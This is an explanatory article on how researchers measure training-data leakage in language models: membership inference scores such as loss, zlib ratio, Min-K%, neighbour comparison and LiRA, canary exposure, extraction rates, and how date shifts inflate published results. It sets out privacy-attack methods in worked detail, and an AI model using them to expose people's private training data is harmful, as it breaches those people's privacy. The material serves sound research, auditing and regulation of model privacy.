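# Membership inference, canary exposure and extraction rates as measures of language-model leakage, and their blind spots

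## What leakage means and how it is measured

A large language model is a statistical model of text that developers fit to an enormous collection of documents, the training data, so that it can continue any passage with words that plausibly come next. Most of what the model learns from those documents is general, such as grammar, facts that many pages repeat, or the format of a business letter. Some of it is specific to a single document, and a person with access to the model can sometimes recover it. They might extract a phone number or a page of a novel, or learn only that a certain medical record was in the training data. Leakage is the information about the training data that someone with access to the model can learn from the model.

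Researchers estimate leakage mainly with three measurements. In membership inference, a tester uses a model's behaviour to judge whether a given text was in its training data. Canary exposure measures how strongly a model retains an artificial secret, the canary, that a tester planted in its training data. An extraction rate is the share of tested training sequences that a model reproduces under a stated procedure. All three start from the probabilities that a model assigns to text.

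### Tokens, probabilities and loss

Before training, software splits every text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses the tokens so far to assign each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text.

Take an invented sentence, "The spare key is in the teapot". Suppose that a model, given "The spare key", assigns 0.5 to "is", then 0.2 to "in", 0.6 to "the" and 0.001 to "teapot". The product of these numbers, 0.00006, is the chance that the model would write exactly those four words if it picked each token at random according to its probabilities. Products shrink with length, so researchers usually work with an average instead. The loss of a text is the average negative log-probability of its tokens, which Meeus, Shilov and colleagues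 (2024), in *SoK*, a review of membership inference on language models, write for a text of *n* tokens as

loss = −(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(token *k* | the tokens before it).

With natural logarithms, the four words contribute 0.69, 1.61, 0.51 and 6.91, and the loss is their average, 2.43. Suppose the developer then trains the model on a household's notes that contain the sentence, and the probability of "teapot" rises to 0.4 while the others stay the same. The loss drops to 0.93, and the probability of the whole phrase rises to 2.4%.

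Low loss means that a text is predictable to the model, which can happen without memorization. A model would assign a low loss to "The spare key is under the mat" even if its training data never contained the sentence, because people often leave spare keys there. Memorization is the information a model holds about a specific training text beyond what general knowledge of language would predict.

### Memorizing, detecting and reproducing

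Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorization, which is a fact about the model, from extraction, which is a fact about its outputs. People often use the two terms interchangeably. Detection is separate from both and concerns what an outsider can conclude. An outsider may be able to tell that a text was in the training data without ever getting the model to write it.

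A model can memorize much more of a book than a user could practically extract. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities that Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's open-weight model, assigns to passages of *The Da Vinci Code* with those it assigns to a recent novel by the same author, published after the model's training data ended. By this measure, the model has memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but the passages that a user could expect to obtain word for word within 100,000 attempts cover only 12.3% of it. The other memorized passages are far more probable than similar unseen prose, but still too improbable to expect within that many attempts. At a probability of 10⁻²¹, a threshold used in the same experiments, a user would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to be 95% sure of getting the passage at least once.

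A successful membership attack also doesn't prove that the model will reproduce the text. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained a model of 140 million parameters on about seven million web texts and ran one of the strongest known membership attacks on it. Of the 1,000 texts that the attack flagged most strongly, 713 were in the training data. They then gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and computed the probability of the next 50. For the easiest of the 713 to extract, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. The model was very small by current standards and was trained in a single pass, so the result doesn't show how often detection and reproduction diverge in commercial systems.

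Each measure therefore answers its own question, and each asks for different access.

| Measure | Question | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Did the developer train on this text? | The text itself and, for most attacks, the model's token probabilities |
| Canary exposure | How strongly does the model retain a secret planted in its training data? | A way to add text before training, and token probabilities afterwards |
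| Extraction rate | How much training text does the model reproduce? | Prompts, the model's outputs or their probabilities, and a copy of the training text for comparison |

What a failed test means depends on the tester's access to the model. Meeus and colleagues sort membership attacks by whether they use the weights, the token probabilities or only the generated text. A developer has all three, but the user of a commercial chatbot may have only the text. A weak result from the text alone is little evidence of what someone with the weights could learn.

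### The membership game

To test a membership attack fairly, researchers set it up as a game. In the version that Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, use, it runs as follows:

1. A challenger draws a training set from some source of data and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a coin. On heads the challenger picks an item from the training set, a member. On tails the challenger draws a fresh item from the same source that is not in the training set, a non-member.
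3. The attacker receives the item, may query the model and draw further data from the source, and guesses how the coin fell.

Meeus and colleagues describe a second version of the game, in which researchers keep one text fixed, train many models, and flip a coin for each model to decide whether its training data includes the text. In both versions, the coin flip makes the result interpretable because members and non-members come from the same source by the same procedure. The only systematic difference between them is the training, so an attacker who does reliably better than chance must be getting that advantage from the model. Training a large model just to play this game costs too much for most researchers. Many have instead assembled members and non-members after the fact, which causes much of the trouble with membership results.

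The game also requires a clear distinction between members and non-members, which isn't always possible with text from the web. A popular quotation may appear in hundreds of documents with small variations. Cooper, Swanberg and their co-authors deal with this by setting a maximum distance in advance. They count a sequence as a member if the training data contains any sequence of the same length within that distance of it, and as a non-member otherwise.

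### True positives, false positives and AUC

Most attacks produce a score for each text, and a higher score means a more confident guess that the text is a member. The attacker picks a threshold and flags every text that scores above it. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack correctly flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

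AUC sums up performance over all thresholds at once. It is the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member, with a tie counting as half; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. (The letters stand for "area under the curve", the curve being TPR plotted against FPR.)

Here are two invented attacks, each tried on 100 members and 100 non-members. Both give only two scores, high and low.

| | Members scored high | Non-members scored high | TPR | FPR | AUC |
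|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 20 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 20% | 0% | 0.60 |
| Attack B | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |

For Attack A, a random member scores higher than a random non-member 20% of the time and ties with it 80% of the time. Counting each tie as half a win gives 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.60. For Attack B, the member scores higher in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of pairs and ties in 48%, which gives 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60. Both attacks also guess correctly 60% of the time. In this test, however, every high score from Attack A belongs to a member, while two in five high scores from Attack B belong to non-members.

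Attack B does even worse outside the laboratory, where members are usually rare among the texts someone might want to check. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 candidate texts were in the training data. At the rates in the table, Attack B would flag 60 members and 3,960 non-members, so only about 1.5% of the texts it flagged would be members. Attack A would flag 20 texts, all of them members.

Carlini and colleagues found this pattern in a real attack. They trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures, held back another 25,000, and guessed "member" whenever the loss was low. The guesses were right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where the attack was most confident of membership, it was right only 48% of the time. At an FPR of 0.1%, its TPR was 0%. The attack beat chance only by recognizing pictures that were *not* in the training set, which is less useful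 for a privacy attack than recognizing pictures that were.

They recommend reporting the TPR at a low fixed FPR, such as 0.1%, and plotting the full curve on a logarithmic scale so that the low end is visible. Many later researchers have adopted this practice. They argue that an attack that confidently identifies a few people has breached those people's privacy even if it fails on everyone else, and that an attack's performance at FPRs above 50% has no practical importance, although that region makes up half the range over which AUC averages. Measuring the TPR at such a low FPR requires a large sample. With 100 non-members, the smallest nonzero FPR a test can register is 1%, so the zero for Attack A in the table would be weak evidence. Estimating a rate of 0.1% accurately takes thousands of non-members.

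The same two rates give the plainest reading of differential privacy, a mathematical bound on how much any single training record can change what a training procedure outputs. Procedures that satisfy it generally limit each record's influence and add random noise. In the simplest form, for any two datasets that differ by one record, the probability of any given outcome changes by at most a factor of *e*^ε, where ε (epsilon) is the privacy parameter. It follows that no attack can have

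TPR > *e*^ε × FPR.

With ε = 1, an attacker who accepts an FPR of 0.1% can reach a TPR of at most 0.27%. With ε = 8, the factor e^ε is nearly 3,000, and the bound hardly limits the attacker at that FPR. Practical versions of the bound add a small allowance, δ, to the right-hand side. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) point out in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* that the rates in this bound are for one particular record, over the randomness of training, while an ordinary membership test averages over a collection of records, even when it reports TPR at low FPR. The bound holds for every dataset and every record.

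### Who relies on the numbers

Developers publish extraction rates when they release models. Cooper, Swanberg and their co-authors call one such rate the standard metric in release reports, citing those for Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemini 1.5. Researchers who propose privacy defences mostly test them with membership inference, and they count a defence as a success if the attack does worse on the defended model. Meeus and colleagues list two other uses that have little to do with privacy: finding copyrighted works in training data and checking whether a developer has trained on the benchmark questions later used to grade the model.

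Courts are a newer audience for these measurements. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, count more than one hundred pending lawsuits claiming that generative AI infringes copyright. Most challenge the training itself, but some concern what a model contains or outputs. In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the English High Court held that an image model was not itself an infringing copy of the pictures in its training data, while a German court sided in November 2025 with GEMA, a music rights society, against OpenAI. The relevant measurement depends on whether a party claims that the model is a copy, which is a question about memorization, or that its outputs are copies, which is a question about extraction. Cooper reports that prospective plaintiffs have been asking about one paper's extraction figures, hoping to cite them, but Cooper considers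 the figures invalid.

The reference document for European data protection authorities is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body that keeps the EU's national regulators consistent with each other. The Irish regulator had asked whether a model trained on personal data still counts as personal data. If the model is anonymous, EU data protection law does not apply to it as such. The Board declined to give a blanket answer. It considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it directly and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries are both insignificant "for any data subject", given all the means that somebody is reasonably likely to use. Regulators may expect tougher testing of a public model than of one that only employees can reach, and they should ideally check that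 the developer has documented the tests and their results. The Board names membership inference and regurgitation of training data among the attacks to test for, and adds that passing such tests is evidence of resistance to those attacks only.

A standard that covers "any data subject" is hard to test with an average. None of the three metrics directly measures the harm people worry about, and each can improve while that harm stays the same. Suppose an attack identifies with certainty ten patients in a training set of 1,000 hospital records, a TPR of 1%. Adding 9,000 records that the attack cannot identify lowers the TPR to 0.1%, but the same ten patients are still exposed. Aerni and colleagues make this objection to every score that averages over a dataset. Canary exposure has a similar problem, because low exposure for a secret planted once is little reassurance about a home address that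 appears on forty web pages. In copyright, the harm is often market substitution, meaning that people use the copy instead of buying the work, and Cooper stresses that an extraction result doesn't by itself show whether this happens. The same extraction rate could result from one complete chapter or from sentences scattered across a whole library. A developer can also lower the rate by filtering the model's output, without changing its weights. The EDPB notes that such measures may reduce the chance of obtaining personal data through queries while leaving the risk of direct extraction unchanged for anyone who has the model.

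## How membership inference attacks score a text

A membership attack has to separate texts in the training data from texts that are merely easy to predict, since both can have a low loss. In the earlier example, training on a household's notes brought the loss on the last four words of "The spare key is in the teapot" down to 0.93. Suppose the same model assigns the last four words of "The spare key is under the mat" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.7. The loss is then 0.62, although the sentence appears nowhere in the training data, so a tester who goes by the loss alone would pick the wrong sentence.

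Most other attacks correct for this by estimating how predictable the text would have been if the model had not trained on it. They differ in where they get that estimate, and the better estimates tend to require more computation.

### Loss, compression and the least likely words

The plain loss attack, which Samuel Yeom and colleagues described in 2018, flags a text *x* whenever

loss(*x*) < γ,

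where γ is the threshold. Using one threshold for every text assumes that all texts start from about the same loss and that training lowers it by about the same amount. Carlini and colleagues showed with images how badly this can fail. They trained 1,024 image classifiers on random subsets of a standard picture collection and compared each picture's losses with and without it in the training set. Some pictures had a low loss even in classifiers whose training set lacked them. Among pictures that started high, training lowered the loss of some much further than others. Text has the same problem. Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, point out that repetitive or very simple short sentences naturally get high probabilities, and that this usually outweighs any effect of training on them.

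The cheapest correction uses a file-compression program. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) introduced it as a way to find memorized passages among texts that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had generated. Many of those texts had spuriously high likelihoods. In the form that *Privacy Evaluation Benchmarks for NLP Models* (2024) gives, the score is

loss(*x*) / zlib(*x*),

where zlib(*x*) is the number of bits the text occupies after compression with the program zlib. A low score suggests a member. One word repeated fifty times has a very low loss, but it also compresses to very few bits, so the division pushes its score back up.

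This corrects for repetition within a text, but hardly at all for familiarity. The two sentences about keys are both 30 characters long with little repetition, so they compress to about the same size, and the one with the mat still ranks ahead of the one with the teapot. The loss is an average per token while the compressed size is a total, so longer texts tend to get lower scores. The comparison is therefore fair only between texts of similar length.

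Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, looked at the least likely words instead of the whole text. Their hypothesis is that an unseen text usually contains a few words that the model finds very improbable, and that training on the text removes most of these outliers. Their score, Min-K%, is

(1/*E*) × Σ log *p*(token | the tokens before it),

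where the sum runs over only the *k*% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and *E* is the number of those tokens. A high score suggests a member. After trying values of *k* from 10 to 50 on separate validation data, they used 20 throughout.

With only four words to score, Min-K% uses the single least likely one. Before the developer trained on the notes, that was "teapot", with a log-probability of −6.91. Afterwards "teapot" had a probability of 0.4, so the least likely word was "in", at −1.61. The score rose by 5.3, while the loss fell by only 1.5, so Min-K% responds strongly to the training. But the sentence about the mat still looks more like a member, because its least likely word, "under", is at −1.20. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Min-K% tends to flag texts made of common words even when the model never trained on them.

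A refinement, Min-K%++, judges each token against the alternatives at the same position. As *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) sets it out, each token gets the score

(log *p*(token | the tokens before it) − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the vocabulary at that position, weighted by their probabilities. The attack then averages the lowest *k*% of these scores.

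Suppose the actual next word has a probability of 10%. If the model gave the remaining 90% to one other word, the score is −3, because that word was much more likely. If it spread the 90% evenly over 90 other words at 1% each, the score is +3, because the actual word was ten times as likely as any other in a position where many words could follow. Plain loss is the same in both cases. To compute the score, the tester needs the probability of every word in the vocabulary at every position, which closed models such as GPT-3 don't provide.

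### Neighbours and reference models

Mattern and colleagues get their estimate from slightly altered copies of the text, its neighbours. The score is

loss(*x*) − average loss of the neighbours,

and a strongly negative value suggests a member. If changing one word leaves a sentence just as natural, a model without special knowledge of the original should find both versions about equally likely. To make the neighbours they used BERT, an older language model that predicts a word from the words on both sides of it, and took the 100 most suitable one-word replacements. Hiding the original word from BERT could have changed the meaning. For "The movie was great", the model might propose "bad". They therefore left the word in place but randomly erased much of its numerical representation, so that BERT had a blurred version of it to work from.

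Suppose a typical neighbour of the teapot sentence ends in "kettle", with a probability of 0.001. The neighbour's loss is 2.43, so the score is −1.50. Suppose a typical neighbour of the mat sentence ends in "rug", with a probability of 0.05. Its loss is 1.28, so the score is −0.66. The order is now right, but the mat sentence still looks somewhat like a member. Stock phrases break the method's assumption, because changing a word in one makes it less likely under any model of English.

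A reference model avoids this by keeping the text fixed and changing the model. The score is

loss under the target model − loss under the reference model.

Subtracting losses amounts to dividing probabilities, so researchers also call this a likelihood ratio. *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models* (2023) divides the two perplexities (*e* raised to the power of each loss), which ranks texts in the same order.

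Let the reference be the same invented model before the developer trained it on the notes. Its loss on the teapot is 2.43, so the score is 0.93 − 2.43 = −1.50. The trained model makes the four words 400 times as probable as the reference does. If the reference's loss on the mat is 0.60, the score there is 0.62 − 0.60 = 0.02. Both models have a low loss on this common sentence, so the subtraction removes its advantage.

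| Score | Teapot (member) | Mat (non-member) | Which looks more like a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss; lower suggests a member | 0.93 | 0.62 | Mat |
| Least likely word, as in Min-K%; higher suggests a member | −1.61 | −1.20 | Mat |
| Loss minus neighbours' loss; lower suggests a member | −1.50 | −0.66 | Teapot |
| Loss minus reference model's loss; lower suggests a member | −1.50 | 0.02 | Teapot |

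In practice, testers rarely have such a convenient reference. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* suggests using a model trained on separate data, or a much smaller model trained on the same data. The second option rests on the conjecture that small models can memorize less, so the small model would still assign a low probability to a rare text that the large model has memorized.

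The attack's success depends heavily on how closely the reference model's training data matches the target's. Mattern and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on 60,000 news summaries and tried to tell them from other summaries in the same collection. At an FPR of 1%, plain loss found 3.5% of the members. Using the original GPT-2 as the reference raised that to 4.2%, and references trained on similar news data reached 4.8% and 4.9%. With a reference trained on a different sample of the same collection, the attack found 18.9%. The neighbour attack, which needs no such data, found 8.3%. An outside attacker will rarely have a clean sample from the target's own source, so the 18.9% is closer to what a developer could achieve in an internal audit.

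*On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks* (2021) found that adjusting scores for each item's difficulty could greatly reduce false positives without reducing accuracy. But *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (2024) observes that the adjustment makes some non-members with medium or high losses look more like members, even though their raw losses would have correctly identified them as non-members. A difference of 1.5 may be decisive for one text and ordinary variation for another, and a single reference model can't show which.

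### The likelihood ratio attack

LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues, measures that variation by training many reference models. (Mattern and colleagues use the same name for attacks with a single reference, which are much weaker.) It treats membership as a choice between two hypotheses: the target model comes from the range of models that training with the text would produce, or from the range that training without it would produce. The attack runs as follows:

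1. Draw many random training sets from data like the target's, and include the text in half of them.
2. Train a reference model on each set, as similar to the target as possible.
3. Compute the text's score under every reference model. Fit one normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, to the scores from models trained with the text and another to the scores from models trained without it.
4. Compute the text's score *s* under the target model, and divide the height of the first curve at *s* by the height of the second.

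In symbols, the result is

Λ = *N*(*s*; μ_in, σ_in) / *N*(*s*; μ_out, σ_out),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each set of scores, and the height of a normal curve is

*N*(*s*; μ, σ) = exp(−(*s* − μ)² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π)).

A ratio above 1 favours membership, and the attacker sets the threshold high enough to keep the FPR low. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test has a higher TPR at the same FPR if the two distributions are exactly right. LiRA only approximates them and reduces each model to a single number per text, so the guarantee doesn't fully apply.

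For image classifiers, Carlini and colleagues used a rescaled confidence, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), as the score because its distribution is close to normal. Hayes and colleagues compared the loss with the averaged raw outputs of a language model and chose the loss, which gave an AUC of 0.678 against 0.576 for the raw outputs.

Suppose that a tester runs LiRA on the sentence about the teapot, with these invented results:

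| Reference models | Mean loss | Standard deviation | Height of the curve at 0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the sentence | 1.20 | 0.30 | 0.887 |
| Trained without it | 2.40 | 0.50 | 0.0106 |

The target's loss of 0.93 is 0.9 standard deviations below the member mean and 2.94 below the non-member mean. At that loss, the member curve is about 84 times as high as the non-member curve, which is strong evidence of membership but not proof. If only one in 100 candidate texts is a member, the probability that this one is a member is about 46%.

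Training makes hardly any difference to the loss on the sentence about the mat. The two curves have means of 0.59 and 0.62, each with a standard deviation of 0.10. At a target loss of 0.62, the ratio is 0.96, so the tester learns almost nothing from the score.

LiRA extends simple subtraction by also using the standard deviations. A difficult text might have means of 4.20 and 5.40, a standard deviation of 1.20 for both curves, and a loss of 3.93 under the target. Its loss, like the teapot's, is 1.47 below the average of the models trained without it, so subtraction gives both texts the same score. But a loss that low is not unusual for this text, and its ratio is only about 2.

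Fitting a normal curve to the reference models' scores also lets the attacker work at very low false-positive rates. An attacker who only counts how many of 256 reference models score as low as the target can't set a rate below 1 in 256, or about 0.4%. The curve extends beyond the observed scores, so the attacker can set a rate of 0.1%, provided that the curve matches the tail of the true score distribution.

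In one of Carlini and colleagues' image tests, LiRA found 8.4% of members at that FPR, while subtracting the reference models' average loss found 1.3% and plain loss found none. They also trained a small GPT-2 model for 20 passes over half of a collection of Wikipedia sentences, and on that model the three methods found 1.4%, 1.1% and 0.1%. Most of LiRA's gain over plain loss on text therefore came from adjusting for difficulty, which subtracting the average loss also does.

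In the full attack, the attacker must know the text before training the reference models and must train new models for each new batch of texts. An offline version uses only models trained without the text, which the attacker can prepare in advance. It estimates how often such a model would produce a score as extreme as the target's. For the teapot, a score drawn from a normal distribution with mean 2.40 and standard deviation 0.50 would be 0.93 or lower only 0.16% of the time. In Carlini and colleagues' tests at an FPR of 0.1%, the offline version's TPR was at most 20% below that of the full attack with the same number of reference models.

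### Cost, access and cheaper attacks

Carlini and colleagues could train 256 reference models because some of their image classifiers took only six minutes each to train. They could also use the same models to test every picture, since each picture was in half of the training sets. Training a large language model even one extra time is usually impractical. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models to run LiRA on language models, but the largest had only about a billion parameters.

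Their experiments also show diminishing returns from adding reference models. On a model with 140 million parameters, going from 1 reference model to 8 raised the AUC by 13.3%, going from 8 to 64 added 7.6%, and going from 128 to 256 added only 0.2%. Most of the benefit came from the first few dozen models, but training even that many copies of a commercial model would be enormously expensive.

RMIA, the robust membership inference attack of Zarifzadeh and colleagues, tries to do more with fewer models. It divides the target model's probability for a text by the average probability under the reference models:

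α(*x*) = *p*_target(*x*) / average *p*_ref(*x*).

RMIA then computes the same quantity for a large set of other texts *z*, which help show what ratio is normal. Its final score is the share of these texts for which α(*x*)/α(*z*) reaches a chosen threshold. In the comparison by Hayes and colleagues, RMIA did better with 4 reference models (an AUC of 0.643 against LiRA's 0.594), and LiRA did better with 64 (0.678 against RMIA's 0.658). RMIA's final score can only change in steps of one comparison text, so working at a false positive rate of 0.01% requires at least 10,000 comparison texts.

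Shi and colleagues considered reference models impractical for the data behind a large pre-trained model. Developers often don't release the training data, so outsiders can't draw a comparable sample, and training a reference model would cost too much even if they could. Researchers therefore turned to scores they could compute from the target model alone.

| Attack | What the tester needs to score a text |
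|---|---|
| Loss, loss/zlib, Min-K% | The probability of each token in the text |
| Min-K%++ | The probability of every word in the vocabulary at each position |
| Neighbours | Token probabilities for the text and about 100 altered copies, and a model to write the copies |
| Single reference model | Token probabilities from the target and from a comparable model |
| RMIA | A few reference models and a large set of other texts |
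| LiRA | Dozens to hundreds of reference models, trained on data like the target's |

To turn any of these scores into a verdict, a tester needs labelled examples, meaning texts whose membership is already known. Without known non-members, the tester can't tell what FPR a threshold produces. When Shi and colleagues looked for copyrighted books in GPT-3's training data, they set their threshold using 50 books that ChatGPT was known to have memorized and 50 that first appeared in 2023. Researchers need a threshold to decide about a single text, though not to report AUC.

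The scores that are easy to compute have been weak. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that most of the attacks it tested did little better than guessing on pre-trained models. High scores elsewhere often come from other differences between the member and non-member texts. More elaborate formulas aren't reliably better. In *OLMo-DETECT*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared 15 attacks that need no labelled examples for scoring, using members and non-members that they had matched for wording and, where possible, for date and quality. The zlib ratio did best, with an average AUC of 0.68, ahead of plain loss at 0.65 and Min-K%++ at 0.56.

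Newer attacks try to get more information from the same model. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes an attack on fine-tuned models, which are existing models that a developer has trained further on a smaller collection of text. The attack uses the model from before fine-tuning as the reference, but counts only the tokens that the fine-tuned model fails to rank first. Where the fine-tuned model's top guess is right, the older model has usually given the token a high probability too, so those positions reveal little. The score is the sum of the increases in log-probability since fine-tuning at the remaining positions, divided by the total size of the decreases there. If three such tokens changed by +2, +1 and −0.5, the score would be 3/0.5 = 6.

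The attack compares the fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning. It needs one run of each and no extra training. It can expose only the fine-tuning data, because both models were trained on the original data and the comparison cancels out its effect.

In *G-Drift MIA*, Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) adjust the model's weights by one small step in the direction that raises the loss on the text, then record how far the model's outputs and internal activations move. A simple classifier, trained on labelled members and non-members, learns to tell from these movements whether a text was in the training data. The method needs access to the weights as well as labelled examples, so it suits a developer or an auditor with full access better than an outside attacker. It is still unclear what the movements mean, because the paper's abstract reports that members move less than non-members,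 while its introduction reports that they move more. Some of the non-members were also deliberately false answers, which a model may handle differently for reasons unrelated to membership.

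## How differences between the test sets inflate membership results

When researchers assemble members and non-members after training, rather than selecting them at random as in the membership game, the two sets may also differ in something unrelated to training, such as their dates. An attack can then score well by detecting this difference, which is called a distribution shift. In 2024 several groups showed that such shifts were large enough to explain much of the success others had reported for attacks on large language models.

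### Members from before the cutoff, non-members from after it

A model can't have trained on text written after its training data ended. An outsider who knows this cutoff date can collect non-members from after it and take likely members from sources that most developers use, such as Wikipedia. Meeus and colleagues trace this method to two papers from 2023, one from their own group. The first reported AUCs of 0.74 on Wikipedia text and 0.88 on books, and the second 0.86 on books and 0.68 on academic papers. Researchers then tested at least ten new attacks on the same texts or on sets built in the same way.

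Shi, Ajith and colleagues built WikiMIA to test Min-K%. Its members are excerpts from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and its non-members come from pages about events in 2023 or later. The set is convenient because it can be used to test any model whose training data ended between those dates. But a page about an event almost always gives its date, so the dates alone can often distinguish members from non-members.

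Suppose that in a test of this kind 30% of the non-members mention a recent year and no member does. (The numbers are invented.) A tester could then ignore the model altogether and rank every text without a recent year above every text with one. A random member then ranks above a random non-member in 30% of pairs and ties with it in the other 70%:

AUC = 0.30 + 0.70/2 = 0.65.

A reader who saw only the AUC would think the tester had found moderate leakage.

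Reporting the TPR at a low FPR helps in this example. Since 70% of non-members also lack a recent year, the rule can't distinguish any member from those non-members. If it flags texts without a recent year at random until its FPR reaches 1%, it finds only 1.4% of the members. The TPR is this low because the distinguishing feature, a recent year, appears only in non-members. A phrase that appeared in 30% of the members and in no non-member would give the same AUC but, like Attack A in the earlier example, would identify those members with no false positives.

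Membership attacks can pick up a text's date indirectly, because the model's probabilities depend on it. A model whose training data ended in 2022 will tend to assign low probability to "2023" and to the names of people and products that became known that year, so later texts get a higher loss. Many articles from 2016 would get a low loss even if the developer had left them out of the training data, and the attack would wrongly classify them as members. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* warns that if the non-members in a test set are later than the members, a threshold chosen on it separates texts by date instead of by membership. Telling earlier texts from later ones can be useful in practice, but it is a different task from membership inference.

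### Guessing membership without the model

To measure how well an attacker could do on a membership test without using the language model, Meeus and colleagues built a bag-of-words classifier, which uses how often each common word appears in a text but not the order of the words. For each of six published test sets, one of them in two versions, they trained the classifier on 80% of the texts, with their labels, and tested it on the remaining 20%.

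| Test set | AUC without the model | Some of the words that gave texts away |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 0.99 | 2014, 2022, 2023 |
| BookMIA (books) | 0.94 | "didn", "wasn", "upon" |
| Project Gutenberg, whole books | at least 0.97 | "gutenberg", "ebook", "http" |
| Project Gutenberg, first and last tenths removed | 0.89 | "colored", "mediæval" |
| arXiv papers | 0.69 | 2007, 2010 |
| ArXivMIA (abstracts) | 0.60 | "training", "github" |
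| StackMIA (questions and answers) | 0.61 | "magnetic", "people" |

On WikiMIA and both sets of books, the classifier did better than the original attacks, which had used the model.

Researchers tried to prevent this problem in a test set drawn from Project Gutenberg, a free online library of old books. They took both members and non-members from books first published between 1850 and 1910, so that the language would be of the same age. But the non-members had joined the library later, after its volunteers changed the standard text at the beginning and end of each file. Cutting off the first and last tenth of every book removed that text, and the classifier still reached 0.89. The more recent additions contained fewer old spellings and fewer racial slurs.

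Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) independently made the same kind of comparison in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*. Their term for a guess that ignores the model, "blind baseline", has caught on. They tried three. The first extracts the dates from a text and checks whether they all fall before a threshold. The second is a bag-of-words classifier. The third is designed to find some members with very few false positives. It searches part of the test set for short sequences of words or characters that are much more common in members than in non-members, then flags any new text that contains one.

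| Test set | Measure | Best published attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Wikipedia, before and after a cutoff | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| arXiv excerpts, before and after a cutoff | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv papers, all earlier ones against one later month | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv papers, one month against the next | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
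| LAION-MI (image captions) | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Some of these baselines are very crude. On WikiMIA, checking whether the latest date in the excerpt falls before 2023 finds 52.3% of members at an FPR of 5%, more than the best published attack. For the set that compares all earlier arXiv papers with those of a single later month, Das and colleagues guessed "member" whenever a paper cited nothing from 2022 or later. This found 10.6% of members with no false positives, because a paper with only old citations is almost certainly old. In the Gutenberg files, one clue was a web link whose ending had changed from ".htm" to ".html".

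Das and colleagues conclude that such evaluations provide no evidence of how much a model leaks about its training data. That is hard to dispute for WikiMIA and Gutenberg, but the evidence from the other sets is a bit less direct. On three of the eight sets, the blind baseline wins by less than one percentage point. The blind classifiers also learn from labelled examples in the test set itself, while most of the attacks apply a fixed formula. A blind baseline therefore shows how much an attacker *could* gain from the shift, but not that a particular attack gained its score that way. The attack might also be picking up some real membership signal. To find out, a tester has to keep the model and the attack the same and change only the non-members.

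### The same attacks with other non-members

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* reports this experiment on the Pythia models, which are open models trained on a public collection of text called the Pile. The Pile's creators held out its official test set at random, so members and non-members come from the same sources and period. The experiment covers five attacks (loss, zlib, Min-K%, neighbours and a single reference model) on models of up to 12 billion parameters and on seven kinds of text.

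With these non-members, no attack exceeded an AUC of 0.6 on any model, except on code from GitHub. On a sample from the whole Pile, AUCs for the largest model ranged from 0.511 for the neighbour attack to 0.558 for the reference-model attack.

The researchers then replaced the held-out Wikipedia articles with articles created in August 2023 or later, more than three years after the members. They also tried a third set of non-members, held-out articles that share little wording with the training data. These are the AUCs for the 12-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text:

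| Attack | Held-out articles | Later articles | Held-out articles with little shared wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.680 | 0.666 |
| Loss/zlib | 0.524 | 0.607 | 0.631 |
| Min-K% | 0.517 | 0.719 | 0.644 |
| Neighbours | 0.520 | 0.626 | 0.612 |
| Reference model | 0.579 | 0.796 | 0.677 |

The reference-model attack's AUC rises from slightly better than guessing to what would look like a strong result, although the model memorized nothing more between one column and the next. The scores also tended to rise as the gap in time between members and non-members grew. The researchers couldn't recreate the exact sets behind the earlier high scores, so they leave open whether dates explain all of the difference.

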